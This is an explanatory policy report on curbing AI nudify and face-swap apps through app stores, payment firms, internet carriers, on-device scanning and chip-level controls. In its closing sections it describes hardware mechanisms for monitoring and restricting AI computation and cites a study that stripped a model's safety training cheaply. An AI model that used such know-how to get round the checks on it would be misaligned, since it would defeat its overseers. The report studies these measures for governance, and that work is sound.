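The threat of removal sometimes worked better. Two apps that produced nudes in January had stopped by April, though they still produced bikini pictures. A Polish developer released a stronger filter for its Android app on the day it answered the project's questions. A developer in Tokyo, whose app sent its requests to Grok, claimed it hadn't known Grok could make such images, then tightened the settings and raised the app's age rating to 18. These developers had ordinary businesses to protect, but others never replied to the project.

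### Why parental controls let the apps through

For the October audit, the project created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. On one Apple account and one Google account, the testers turned on parental controls that limited the boy to apps rated 13 or under and required a parent to approve downloads and purchases. Neither company had suggested these controls when the testers set up the accounts.

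The Apple account with controls could still download 24 nudify apps and the Google one 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). That is at most 75 different apps, so at least 60 of the 135 apps could be downloaded only on accounts without controls. The controls helped, but probably less than a parent who turned them on would expect.

The age rating was the weak point. Developers describe their own apps, and those with a nudify feature to hide have every reason not to mention it. In the January audit, one video app that could undress people was rated 9 and over on Apple's store and 13 and over on Google's. A face-swap app was rated suitable for everyone on Google's store but 17 and over on Apple's. Google says that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. 商傳媒 describes a face-swap app that was rated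 4 and over even though its advertising icon showed oral sex, a mistake anyone could have found by looking at the icon.

Some American legislators want app stores to verify their users' ages. That would not have helped here, because both stores already had the boy's age and applied it to the wrong ratings.

### What 5.5 billion downloads measure

The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, according to estimates by the analytics company AppMagic that the Tech Transparency Project published. In January, AppMagic estimated 705 million downloads for the 64 apps. The October searches used broader terms, which probably brought in mainstream photo and video editors with enormous numbers of customers, so the eightfold rise in downloads over nine months may not reflect an equal rise in abuse.

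The figure counts every installation of these apps, so someone who used a photo editor to brighten a holiday picture counts as much as someone who used it to make a fake nude of a classmate. It therefore measures roughly how many people could easily have made a sexualised image. The measure is rough because many people install several apps, or the same app on several phones.

Removing all 135 apps would also take an editing tool away from ordinary customers. Suppose one download in every 100 led to a fake nude, an invented figure that may be far too high. Removal would then affect 99 ordinary customers for each abuser. A store could avoid most of that loss by requiring the developers to install a nudity filter and removing only the apps that didn't comply.

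The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, and much of it presumably came from lawful editing. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) says that Apple and Google themselves made the full amount, but at the top commission rate of 30%, their cut would be about $1.2 billion.

### What a store would learn by testing

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, studied apps that aren't presented as nudify apps. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. Most lacked the feature needed for the test, crashed or had left the store. The remaining 155 let users combine any two photographs.

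The researchers tried each app with four pairs of AI-generated images, covering men and women with lighter and darker skin. The results were:

- 109 apps put the face on the naked body in all four tests.
- 16 apps refused some of the pairs. Half of these failed only on a person with darker skin.
- 30 apps refused all four.

The 30 refusals show that a face-swap app can have a working filter and still perform ordinary swaps. Most of the others could probably add one easily. Among the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on a server, where the developer can check images before returning them.

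Store reviewers couldn't have identified the unsafe apps from their descriptions or terms of service. No app's description mentioned undressing people. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 36 prohibited sexually explicit content in their terms of service, about the same proportion as among the safe apps. Popularity didn't predict safety either. A reviewer has to upload pictures and check the output, and may have to pay first, since about half of the unsafe apps charged for face swaps.

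Apple and Google could easily afford to test apps this way. Judging by the study's average prices, access to all the apps that charged cost a little over $400, and three researchers carried out the whole project. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly run such tests on a sample of AI image apps. They also want legislators to protect people who run them in good faith, because the tests require nude images, even if artificial ones.

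Among the testable apps, 80% of those in Apple's store were unsafe, compared with 59% in Google's. One possible reason is that Google already required AI apps to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule for them. But the two stores' search results differ in other ways, and Google's rule was not very effective by itself, since 59% of its testable apps still lacked protection.

### San Francisco's demand and Apple's new rules

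In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudify and face-swap apps and Google five. According to TechSpot, the letters argued that both companies were helping to sell illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, handling the payments and keeping a share. Chiu gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. In *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), Malwarebytes interprets the argument as being more about payment systems than content moderation. This argument is sensible because a company that collects the money for a product can't easily claim to know nothing about the sale.

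Chiu also had a practical reason to pursue the stores, since Apple and Google are both in California. Only three of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested came from developers in the United States, and an American official may struggle to collect a fine from a developer in India or Vietnam.

Apple replied that it had removed three of the eight apps, was closing their developers' accounts and had warned four others, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Apple didn't say in its reply what it had done about the eighth. Google said it acts against apps that people report for breaking its rules. A month later, Apple removed two more apps of the same kind, which had advertised on Meta's platforms, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*.

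Apple changed its App Store rules on 16 October, as Mendes reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026), three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October audit. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two main changes. Apps must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, or Apple will remove the app. Apple can also expel developers from its developer programme if they add a forbidden feature after review.

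Sherman suggests that the new rules may be empty talk, since Apple already prohibited nudify apps. That is fair for apps whose main purpose is undressing people, but the rule on prevention also requires developers of face-swap apps and photo editors to stop misuse. Previously, they could say that they had built an innocent tool and that users had misused it. Google's experience suggests that such a rule will achieve little unless Apple also tests the apps. Wired's report on the disguised network appeared about two weeks after the change, which is too soon to tell whether Apple is testing them.

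### Ways round the store

People who can't find a nudify app in a store can use a website. The sites that San Francisco sued in 2024 received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). By June 2025, ten had shut down and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business permanently, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Finding another site isn't hard. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudify services on Reddit, where less technically skilled users tend to gather.

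Android users can also install apps without going through Google's store, which Apple allows much less freely. None of the audits measured how many people get nudify apps this way, and website visits can't be compared with app downloads, so the share of fake nudes made with apps from the stores is unknown. A store ban probably works best on people acting on impulse, including teenagers, who might not bother to look elsewhere.

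### Does cutting off payment work?

Payment companies could also act as gatekeepers, because websites that charge for fake nudes need a way to collect the money. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 US states and territories wrote to leading technology and financial companies, urging them to act against non-consensual sexual material, as Sherman recounts. Much like app stores, payment companies can cut off a whole business but don't see any of the pictures.

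The clearest evidence that this pressure works comes from Civitai, a model-hosting site that banned models of real people partly in response to its payment processors. Civitai had a large lawful business to protect, so the threat was serious. But the payment processors could do nothing about copies that users saved and moved to another site.

A service that makes its money from fake nudes has less lawful business to save. If it lost its payment provider, it would have to close or find another way to charge. None of the audits followed such a service after that happened, so it isn't clear which usually happens. Some features are also free. The Tech Transparency Project made all its January test images without paying, and one app offered up to four free videos a day to users who watched advertisements. Cutting off card payments wouldn't stop that app from earning money unless the advertising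 companies dropped it too.

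## What happens when internet carriers block an AI service?

A nudify website doesn't need app stores and might survive losing its payment company, but it can't reach visitors without the carriers that connect them to the internet. A government with no power over a foreign website's owner can therefore order domestic carriers to block the site, as governments in Southeast Asia did with Grok. Blocks on AI services are recent, so most of the evidence comes from attempts to stop child abuse images, neo-Nazi propaganda and pirated football broadcasts.

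### Three ways to block

Every website has a numerical address, called an IP address, which belongs to the computer that hosts it. The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into that address. When someone types a name into a browser, the browser normally looks it up on the carrier's DNS server, then sends its request to the address it receives. The carrier can intervene in three ways:

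1. To block by name, the carrier changes the entry in its DNS server, so that anyone who looks up the banned name gets an error or a wrong address.
2. To block by address, the carrier sets its routers to discard all traffic bound for the banned IP address.
3. To inspect traffic, the carrier installs equipment that reads each request for a web page and discards requests for banned pages.

In its simplest form, blocking an IP address also cuts off email, chat and everything else on the same computer, as Dornseif (2003) pointed out in *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*. Users see an ordinary connection error, with no sign that the site has been blocked. Carriers that inspect the content of traffic can block far more precisely, and could in principle remove a single paragraph from a page.

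Inspection works only if the equipment can read the traffic, and most websites now encrypt it. The carrier can then identify at most which site a user is visiting, and only while the site's name remains unencrypted. It therefore can't block a single chatbot answer without blocking the whole chatbot.

A carrier that blocks a whole service stops every harmful request and every harmless one, so in the base-rate formula for filters, c and w both equal 1 and the share of correct blocks equals the base rate, b. If 100 of every 1,000,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful, the carrier stops 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one. A site that only undresses people in photos has a base rate close to 1, so blocking it would stop very little lawful use. Carriers also can't separate an AI tool from a larger product at the same name and address, so if a social network offers a chatbot there, they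 have to block both or neither.

### Pennsylvania's blocking law

A site that deserves to be blocked may share its address with sites that don't. The court opinion in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (DuBois, 2004) gives the clearest account of what can happen when carriers block a shared address.

In February 2002, Pennsylvania passed a law that required carriers to cut off access to child pornography within five business days of a notice from the state's attorney general. The maximum penalties for failing to comply were a $30,000 fine and seven years in prison. No state had previously tried to make carriers liable for material from people they had no direct relationship with.

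The law provided for court orders, but officials obtained only one. Instead, they sent carriers about 470 informal notices, which covered 376 web addresses. No judge reviewed these notices, and officials never told the owners of the targeted sites about them. AOL, then one of the largest carriers, believed the state would prosecute it if it ignored them.

The carriers could choose how to comply, and the judge, Jan DuBois, compared their options in detail:

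| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Keeps working if the site changes its address, and spares unrelated names at the same address | Misses customers with their own DNS servers, including many businesses, and blocks every page under the name |
| By address | Reaches all of the carrier's customers, and most carriers already had the equipment | Blocks every site at the address |
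| By inspection | Blocks only the banned page | No carrier could run it across its whole network, and it would have cost Verizon millions of dollars |

Carriers mostly blocked by IP address. Comcast did so for 125 of its 126 notices. It had first tried blocking by domain name, but the change took three days to reach all its servers.

The carriers tried to block fewer than 400 sites and also blocked about 1,190,000 innocent ones, so only about 0.03% of the blocked sites were intended targets. The total is a rough estimate, and it counts sites rather than visits, so a family's home page counts as much as a newspaper. Nearly all of the blocked sites were hosted at three addresses, each with hundreds of thousands of sites. The total excludes perhaps 500,000 more sites, all pages on one Spanish hosting service, that Verizon blocked by name. Blocking by name is safer than blocking by address only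 when the name belongs to a single publisher.

Laura Blain, who ran the websites of a rural community centre and a charter school, found in July 2003 that she couldn't open either site. She and her hosting company spent days looking for a fault before she called her carrier, Epix. Epix had blocked an address that her sites shared with at least 15,574 others. The local government had just restored the community centre's funding and used its website to monitor the centre. Blain had to buy new hosting for the school.

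Asking the hosting company to delete the material worked much better. State officials did this in more than 70 cases, and every company complied, without affecting any other site. This fits the layers principle, since the host is much closer to the content. But carriers were reluctant to rely on it because they would have faced prosecution if a host had changed its mind, and some foreign hosts might have refused.

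DuBois struck the law down. It failed even the more lenient of the two constitutional tests that might have applied, because the state had no evidence that blocking had reduced child abuse, and there was abundant evidence that it had suppressed lawful speech. The procedure was also inadequate because site owners had no chance to object before a block. The blocks also had effects well beyond Pennsylvania, because AOL could apply them only to its entire global network.

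### Blocks that outlive their targets

Most of Pennsylvania's blocks were still in place at the time of the trial, although 45 of the targeted sites had disappeared. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the non-profit that brought the case, bought one of the blocked domain names and used it for a page about the lawsuit.

German officials had a similar problem. In February 2002, the district government of Düsseldorf ordered 78 internet providers to block two neo-Nazi sites hosted in the United States. It had earlier considered blocking a third, front14.org, which was an extremist portal in late 2001. Dornseif found that by spring 2002 the domain led to a web directory with no obvious political agenda.

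The Düsseldorf orders were also hard to obey precisely. They named two web pages, but their stated reasons mentioned other pages and whole sites, so providers couldn't be sure what to block. Officials preferred blocking by domain name, which they thought was cheap and simple. Dornseif showed that the common DNS software wasn't designed to hide one entry without affecting the rest. Unless a provider copied all the other records under a domain name and kept them up to date, it would also stop email to that name and cut off neighbouring sites. The orders covered only the web, so a provider that complied in the easiest way would also block communication they didn't ban.

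### How many sites share an address?

Overblocking on Pennsylvania's scale isn't inevitable. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues looked up the IP addresses of about 8.6 million site names every day for two weeks (*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, 2020). They found that 70.5% of the IPv4 addresses hosted only one site, but only 17.5% of the sites had an IPv4 address to themselves.

Both figures can be true because a few addresses host a very large number of sites. On a street with nine houses and one large block of flats, 90% of the buildings contain a single household, but most households live in the flats. The address with the most sites in the study belonged to Google and hosted 382,000, mostly blogs.

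Hoang and colleagues then examined several popular lists of addresses to block, and concluded that using them would do relatively little collateral damage. Reputable organisations had compiled the lists carefully, and the vast majority of the listed addresses had only one blocked site. This is good evidence that a careful list can work, but weaker evidence about government orders, because the target may be on a shared address that the carrier must either block anyway or leave alone. An AI service on its own server would be easy to block without blocking other sites, but one behind a large shared provider such as Cloudflare would not.

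### Football and the thirty-minute rule

Recent blocking of pirated football broadcasts in Italy and Spain has prioritized speed over care. A pirated broadcast is worth most while the match is on, so leagues want carriers to block it within minutes.

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, began operating in early 2024. A rights holder reports a domain name or IP address, and carriers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the carriers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator that runs the system, checks the report first. In February 2024, a block on one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, a rights holder reported a domain name that Google uses for parts of Google Drive and YouTube, and both services went down in Italy for several hours.

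AGCOM doesn't publish its list. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute* (2025), worked from a leaked copy, which they checked against two websites that report whether an address or name is on the list. By June 2025, it held 10,918 addresses and more than 42,000 names. The researchers found 7,114 other names that the blocks affected wholly or partly, even though nobody had reported them. Only 1,931 of these led to a working website, and the researchers looked at every one:

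- 510 had nothing to do with streaming.
- 617 were streaming sites.
- 804 were impossible to classify, often because the page was empty or restricted.

Blocks by address caused 508 of the 510 confirmed mistakes. The wrongly blocked sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since the researchers counted only sites they could find and open. But 617 of the unreported sites were streaming sites, so some of the apparent collateral damage benefited the rights holders.

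On average, the mistaken blocks had affected each of these names for about 320 days. Addresses also change hands, and Sommese and colleagues found 451 that Italy had blocked and that remained blocked after companies put them up for lease. A Portuguese hosting company noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked for a new address without ever learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one. Since late 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they first have to discover it.

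Spain's blocks are shorter but far wider. A Barcelona court authorised them in December 2024 at the request of LaLiga, the top football league, and carriers began blocking in February 2025. The best measurements come from *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit whose volunteers test internet connections around the world.

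OONI compared tests from Spain with tests from Frankfurt between January and June 2026. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from Germany. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular site names used the blocked addresses. During most matches, carriers blocked 4 to 20 of the addresses OONI could test, affecting more than 400,000 names at once. Over the whole period, the blocks affected 554,507 names, about 6% of the list. These included sites for the Australian Senate, several branches of Amnesty International and Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling.

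The damage depended far more on which IP addresses the carriers blocked than on how many. Cloudflare hosted about 90% of the affected domain names. Amazon had more than twice as many blocked addresses as Cloudflare but only about 2% of the affected names, because it gives more of its customers their own addresses.

OONI inferred from the shared addresses that the sites were unreachable, without trying to open each one. Its total also includes the pirate sites themselves, but OONI missed some addresses because volunteers couldn't test them all. Sommese and colleagues confirmed each of their 510 cases by looking at the page, so the Spanish and Italian totals aren't comparable.

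OONI found a false security certificate on connections to 7,334 addresses on one Spanish network, Digi. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real site, and would normally warn the user about an invalid one like this. A carrier that wanted to read encrypted conversations with a chatbot would have to impersonate the site in a similar way, which would trigger the same warning unless users' devices trusted the carrier's certificate.

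Most Spanish carriers lifted their blocks soon after the match ended. Sommese and colleagues recommend a similar time limit for Italy. They would abandon blocking by address and allow blocking by name only as a last resort, for the length of the event. That limit would be little use against an AI service, which is always available. A block on a chatbot or a nudify site would have to be permanent, or last until the company changed its product, and any unrelated sites caught by the block would be cut off for as long.

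### Who supplies the figures?

Many claims about football piracy come from organisations with money at stake. LaLiga puts its annual losses at €600–700 million, according to the News Media Coalition's *Spain's Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy*, while Sommese and colleagues cite a LaLiga estimate of around €200 million. An alliance of more than 50 sports bodies calls piracy an "existential threat to sport itself". The News Media Coalition is also an industry group. It represents news organisations, and IP blocks could affect some of their websites.

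Some critics also have a commercial stake. Vercel, which has complained of indiscriminate blocking in Spain, is a hosting company whose customers lost access during matches. OONI and the University of Twente, where most of the Italian study's authors work, have no obvious commercial stake, but their studies measured the damage much better than the benefits. Neither study counted how many people stopped watching pirated football.

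### Do blocks keep people away?

People who aren't looking hard for a blocked service may well give up. In the Pennsylvania case, DuBois found that home users who weren't seeking child pornography were unlikely to get round a block by name to any great degree, because that took knowledge and several fiddly steps. Dornseif found that most ways of evading a block were complex, burdensome or dependent on somebody else's help, and rejected the common claim that anyone can do it easily. Both judgements are more than 20 years old, and evasion tools have since become easier to use.

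Dornseif describes an experiment that shows how passive users can be. In 2000, two students at a German art and design university secretly altered the web pages that others saw on most of its workstations. They swapped the names of politicians and inserted advertisements from a made-up government body. About 250 students and the staff used the machines for months, mostly without noticing. Even after the pair revealed the experiment and published instructions for undoing the changes, most students left them in place. But these students could still read nearly everything they wanted, so they had less reason to act than someone whose favourite site is blocked.

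Blocks seem to deter people less when they want something in particular. When Dutch courts ordered carriers to block The Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated files, the share of the population using its material did not change, according to a study that Sommese and colleagues cite. Suppliers also seem to evade blocks. Of 6,630 names on the Italian list with usable records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Some of those websites may have moved for ordinary reasons, and a block on the name could still stop many visitors, so the figures don't show how many viewers got through.

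Governments and courts have responded by requiring more kinds of companies to block sites. Italy extended its rules in October 2024 to companies that run DNS servers or VPNs (virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic through computers elsewhere). In February 2026, LaLiga and its broadcasting partner, the carrier Telefónica, reportedly obtained Spanish orders requiring two VPN companies to block 16 websites. Rights holders evidently regard VPNs as a serious way around blocks, but these measures don't show how many people use VPNs to reach blocked sites.

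Like an app store ban, a carrier block on a nudify site would probably work best against people acting on impulse. If carriers blocked a general-purpose chatbot, the people who gave up trying to reach it would mostly be ordinary users with harmless questions.

### When ChatGPT left Italy

OpenAI, not internet carriers, blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, a case that accounts of AI blocking often mention. On 30 March, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The company then shut out Italian users, and let them back in on 28 April after changing its privacy information and adding an age check.

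The authority could do this because OpenAI was willing to comply. The company could close one product in one country without affecting other websites, and could reopen it as soon as the dispute ended. Blocking by carriers becomes useful when a company ignores the order, but that is also when the company is most likely to move its service to new internet addresses.

*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) looks for traces of the suspension in OONI's Italian data. It reports a fall in one type of network measurement, "HTTP Invalid Requests", between 27 March and 11 April, which it treats as the period of the ban. But the fall began three days before the authority's order, and the suspension continued for more than two weeks after 11 April. The figures are daily counts from tests that volunteers ran on their connections. They don't measure visits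 to ChatGPT or VPN use, so they can't show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT despite the suspension.

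## Can phones, computers and chips enforce limits on AI?

Carriers and API hosts can't restrict what someone does with a model downloaded to a home computer, so any limit has to be enforced on the computer itself.

People often confuse three kinds of control on phones, computers and chips. The owner can choose a filter, such as one that blurs nude pictures on a child's phone. A government or manufacturer can impose scanning, in which software searches the owner's files and reports what it finds to somebody else. A chipmaker can design the processors that run AI to count or restrict computation.

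A filter and a scan may recognise pictures in the same way but serve different interests. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by 14 security researchers, points out that antivirus programs and ad blockers protect the user of a device, whereas scanning acts against the user.

### Known files and new images

Software can recognise a forbidden picture by perceptual hashing or with a classifier. Perceptual hashing reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, which barely changes if somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format. The software then compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known forbidden images. For child sexual abuse images, organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) compile the lists, so technology companies don't have to store the images. A classifier learns from examples of forbidden and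 innocent pictures, then estimates which kind a new picture is.

A fake nude that someone generated a minute ago isn't on any list of known images, so only a classifier can catch it. Fingerprints become useful later, if the image spreads and somebody catalogues it. Two fingerprints can match by coincidence even when the pictures look nothing alike, whereas a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag pictures that resemble its target, such as a baby in the bath.

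### Apple's 2021 scanning plan

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known abuse images that could have run on more than a billion devices. As Abelson and colleagues describe it, the system would have worked in four steps:

1. Apple would send every device the same list of fingerprints. An image would qualify only if child-safety organisations in two different jurisdictions had both supplied it.
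2. If the owner used iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the device would compare each photograph in its library with the list, using a fingerprint function called NeuralHash. Encryption would hide the results from the owner, and from Apple too until there were 30 matches.
3. After 30 matches, Apple's servers could see low-resolution copies of the matching pictures.
4. Apple would check these with a second fingerprint function and then a human reviewer.

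The threshold of 30 protected well against chance matches. Suppose one photograph in a million matched the list by chance (an invented rate) and everyone stored 20,000 photographs. Among a billion users, about 20 million would have at least one false match, but essentially nobody would have 30.

That calculation assumes that errors happen independently, but an attacker could cause many of them deliberately. Outsiders took barely two weeks to extract a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software. Chance matches were rare. Abelson and colleagues show two pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint, from a collection of 14 million. Deliberate matches were easy to make, and within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made pictures that matched a target of their choice. An attacker could have sent 30 harmless-looking pictures like these to a victim. Apple's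 later checks would probably have cleared the victim, but a flood of such pictures might have overwhelmed the reviewers.

Fingerprints can also fail to match altered images. In an experiment that Abelson and colleagues cite, almost imperceptible changes hid 99.9% of images from detection.

The main objection concerned the list of images, and better matching would not have answered it. Nobody can lawfully publish abuse images, so owners could not have checked what their phones were searching for. Only Apple's policy would have kept other pictures off the list. The rule about two jurisdictions makes tampering harder, but Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would have done if Russia and Belarus had submitted the same images. They also thought that a minimal change would let this kind of software search everything on a phone. China had already required computer makers to supply Green Dam, a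 supposed pornography filter that also searched for political terms.

Apple's design had one privacy advantage. Companies that scan photographs on their own servers can look at all of them, whereas Apple would have learned nothing from its scan about anyone with fewer than 30 matches. But people who upload a picture know they are giving it to a company, and many regard their phone as private.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It kept a separate feature from the same announcement, a classifier that warns children who are about to send or receive a nude picture. The original version would also have alerted the parents of children under 13. Abelson and colleagues warned that these alerts could reveal to parents that their child is gay.

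### How accurate is nudity detection?

Android phones have had a similar classifier since November 2024. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes it as a service for other apps, although only Google Messages used it at the time. The classifier checks pictures on the phone itself, blurs those it classes as nude and shows a warning.

Published tests of nudity classifiers show high error rates, but they cover general-purpose models rather than the software on Apple's and Google's phones. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested a Google model called ShieldGemma 2 on 1,054 images. The model scored 76.68% on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexual) with recall (the share of sexual images that the model flags):

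F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss nearly a quarter of the sexual images, and nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong. ShieldGemma 2's developers had reported a score of only 64.2%. *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the instructions to the model or the mix of images may explain the gap. Because the scores differ so much, neither is a good guide to how a classifier would perform on a teenager's phone.

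A developer can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), OpenAI's moderation model raised no false alarms but missed many of the nude images.

The base rate matters here too. Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures on a child's phone is nude, and that a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct, and a child who looked at 100 pictures a day would get about one false alarm daily. That would be a minor nuisance if the child could tap to see the picture, but a bigger problem if the phone refused to photograph a rash for a doctor.

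### Britain's plan for compulsory filters

The British government wants phones to block nude pictures on children's devices, not just blur them. In June 2026, it gave Apple and Google three months to show how they would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing such pictures. Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible, told Parliament on 8 September that both companies had made significant commitments (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Apple had already introduced age checks in its operating system and tightened protections in iMessage and FaceTime. But Nandy judged the companies' proposals inadequate and promised a law.

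Under the law described in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), phones would have to block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filters would be on by default, and only adults who had proved their age could take, view or send nude images. The government will reconsider whether it needs the law if the companies act first.

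Much of the government's case concerns pictures that children take of themselves, often under pressure from a blackmailer. The IWF found such pictures in 91% of its reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024. Its service for children received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A filter in the camera could stop some of these pictures from being taken, which a filter on a website can't do.

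The plan would also affect nudify apps. A classifier in the operating system works regardless of which app produced a picture, so it could stop a 14-year-old from seeing a fake nude of a classmate even if the store had mistakenly approved the app. It would not stop an adult who had passed the age check.

But a filter that covers every app needs deep access to the phone. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner in the operating system could monitor all apps and control the device, so a flaw in it could expose everything on the phone. If the scanner worked only inside one app, users could avoid it by switching to another.

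Some politicians want to go further. On 1 December, Nandy said the government was considering requiring every smartphone to carry software that blocks child sexual abuse material (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*). About 50 Labour MPs reportedly support such blocking. In November, Jess Phillips, a former minister, had called for detection software on phones. A campaigner quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026) called the proposal "experimental AI spyware".

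The word "spyware" fits software that reports what it finds better than software that only blocks a picture. Blocking a picture without reporting it is less intrusive than Apple's plan, under which a stranger could have examined the owner's photographs. But abuse images are illegal for everyone, so owners presumably couldn't turn the software off by proving their age. They would then have to trust that no later government would add reporting.

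Blocking abuse images is also technically harder than blocking nudity, because a classifier has to judge whether the person pictured is a child. In NIST's 2024 tests, software that estimated age from faces was off by a few years on average, so many pictures of young adults would be hard to classify. A classifier trained on abuse images could also leak them, because people can sometimes extract training images from a model they possess. Abelson and colleagues therefore expect that companies would have to keep large parts of such a classifier on their own servers. Matching images against fingerprints of known abuse images doesn't require judging age, but it misses newly generated images.

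### Who controls the machine?

A filter on a device works only if the user can't remove it or doesn't want to. Apple and Google largely decide what an ordinary phone will run, but the owner of a home computer can normally delete programs, including a filter, or install a different operating system. Somebody who downloads a model to make fake nudes has good reason to remove the filter, and the control over the computer that lets them run the model also lets them remove the filter.

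This matters more as local models become easier to use. Gomes notes that standalone programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware.

Device filters can still work on local models when a parent or employer manages the machine. Governments could extend such control to everyone by requiring manufacturers to lock computers as tightly as phones. Filters would then be harder to remove, but the maker of the operating system would decide which models people could run on their own computers.

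### What a chip can measure

Owners can delete software much more easily than they can alter a processor, so some researchers propose building controls into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose and readiness. The table shows most of them. Attestation here means a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Restriction |
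|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, power meters, software that spots AI training | Inspections of data centres | Suspending cloud customers, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks, chip registries, locating chips by software | Attestation with existing commercial chips | Limits on the size of computer clusters |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches and licences in the chip |
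| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve | Limits on connections between chips |

The mechanisms available now mostly monitor data centres from outside. Power meters, for instance, show that a data centre is busy but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also uses network activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to hide what they are running.

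Researchers are closer to a way of checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method could show that someone had smuggled a chip abroad, but not what they were using it for.

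The most ambitious designs would require a chip to hold a licence. In one, thousands of tiny security circuits each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuits disable the chip until its owner gets a new licence. Even 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5% to a chip with 80 billion transistors. The time needed to introduce these controls is a bigger obstacle than the space they take up on the chip. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely.

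None of these designs would enable a chip to detect what a model is producing. A processor just does arithmetic on numbers. Making a fake nude takes the same kinds of operations as making a holiday picture, and about as many, so a limit on computation would stop both or neither.

Chips could help indirectly through attestation. A law could require them to run only models with an approved filter. The filter would check the pictures, and the chip would confirm that the filter was in place. But someone would have to approve every model and every altered version, and hosting sites carry millions of them. Ansari thinks a secure area in Arm's chip designs might one day help to monitor models on small devices.

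### Moving control of open-weight models to hardware

Gomes makes the fullest case for this approach, preferring hardware safeguards to restrictions on releasing weights. Open-weight models are already in circulation, and no single country can contain them. Under Gomes's proposal, chips would log training runs and limit the computation available for unattested work.

Gomes cites a study in which researchers undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20, but a limit low enough to prevent such a small job would also prevent a great deal of ordinary work. Ansari cites a similar warning from Puri that limits strict enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

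Most current proposals also concern chips that people don't have at home. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls on the few companies that train the most advanced models, typically on large numbers of advanced chips, sometimes more than 100,000. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. O'Gara and colleagues see this as an advantage, because rules for those chips would leave nearly all other computing alone. The rules would also miss somebody making fake nudes on a gaming computer. Extending them to gaming hardware would affect huge numbers of harmless users and still not reach machines people already own. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware.

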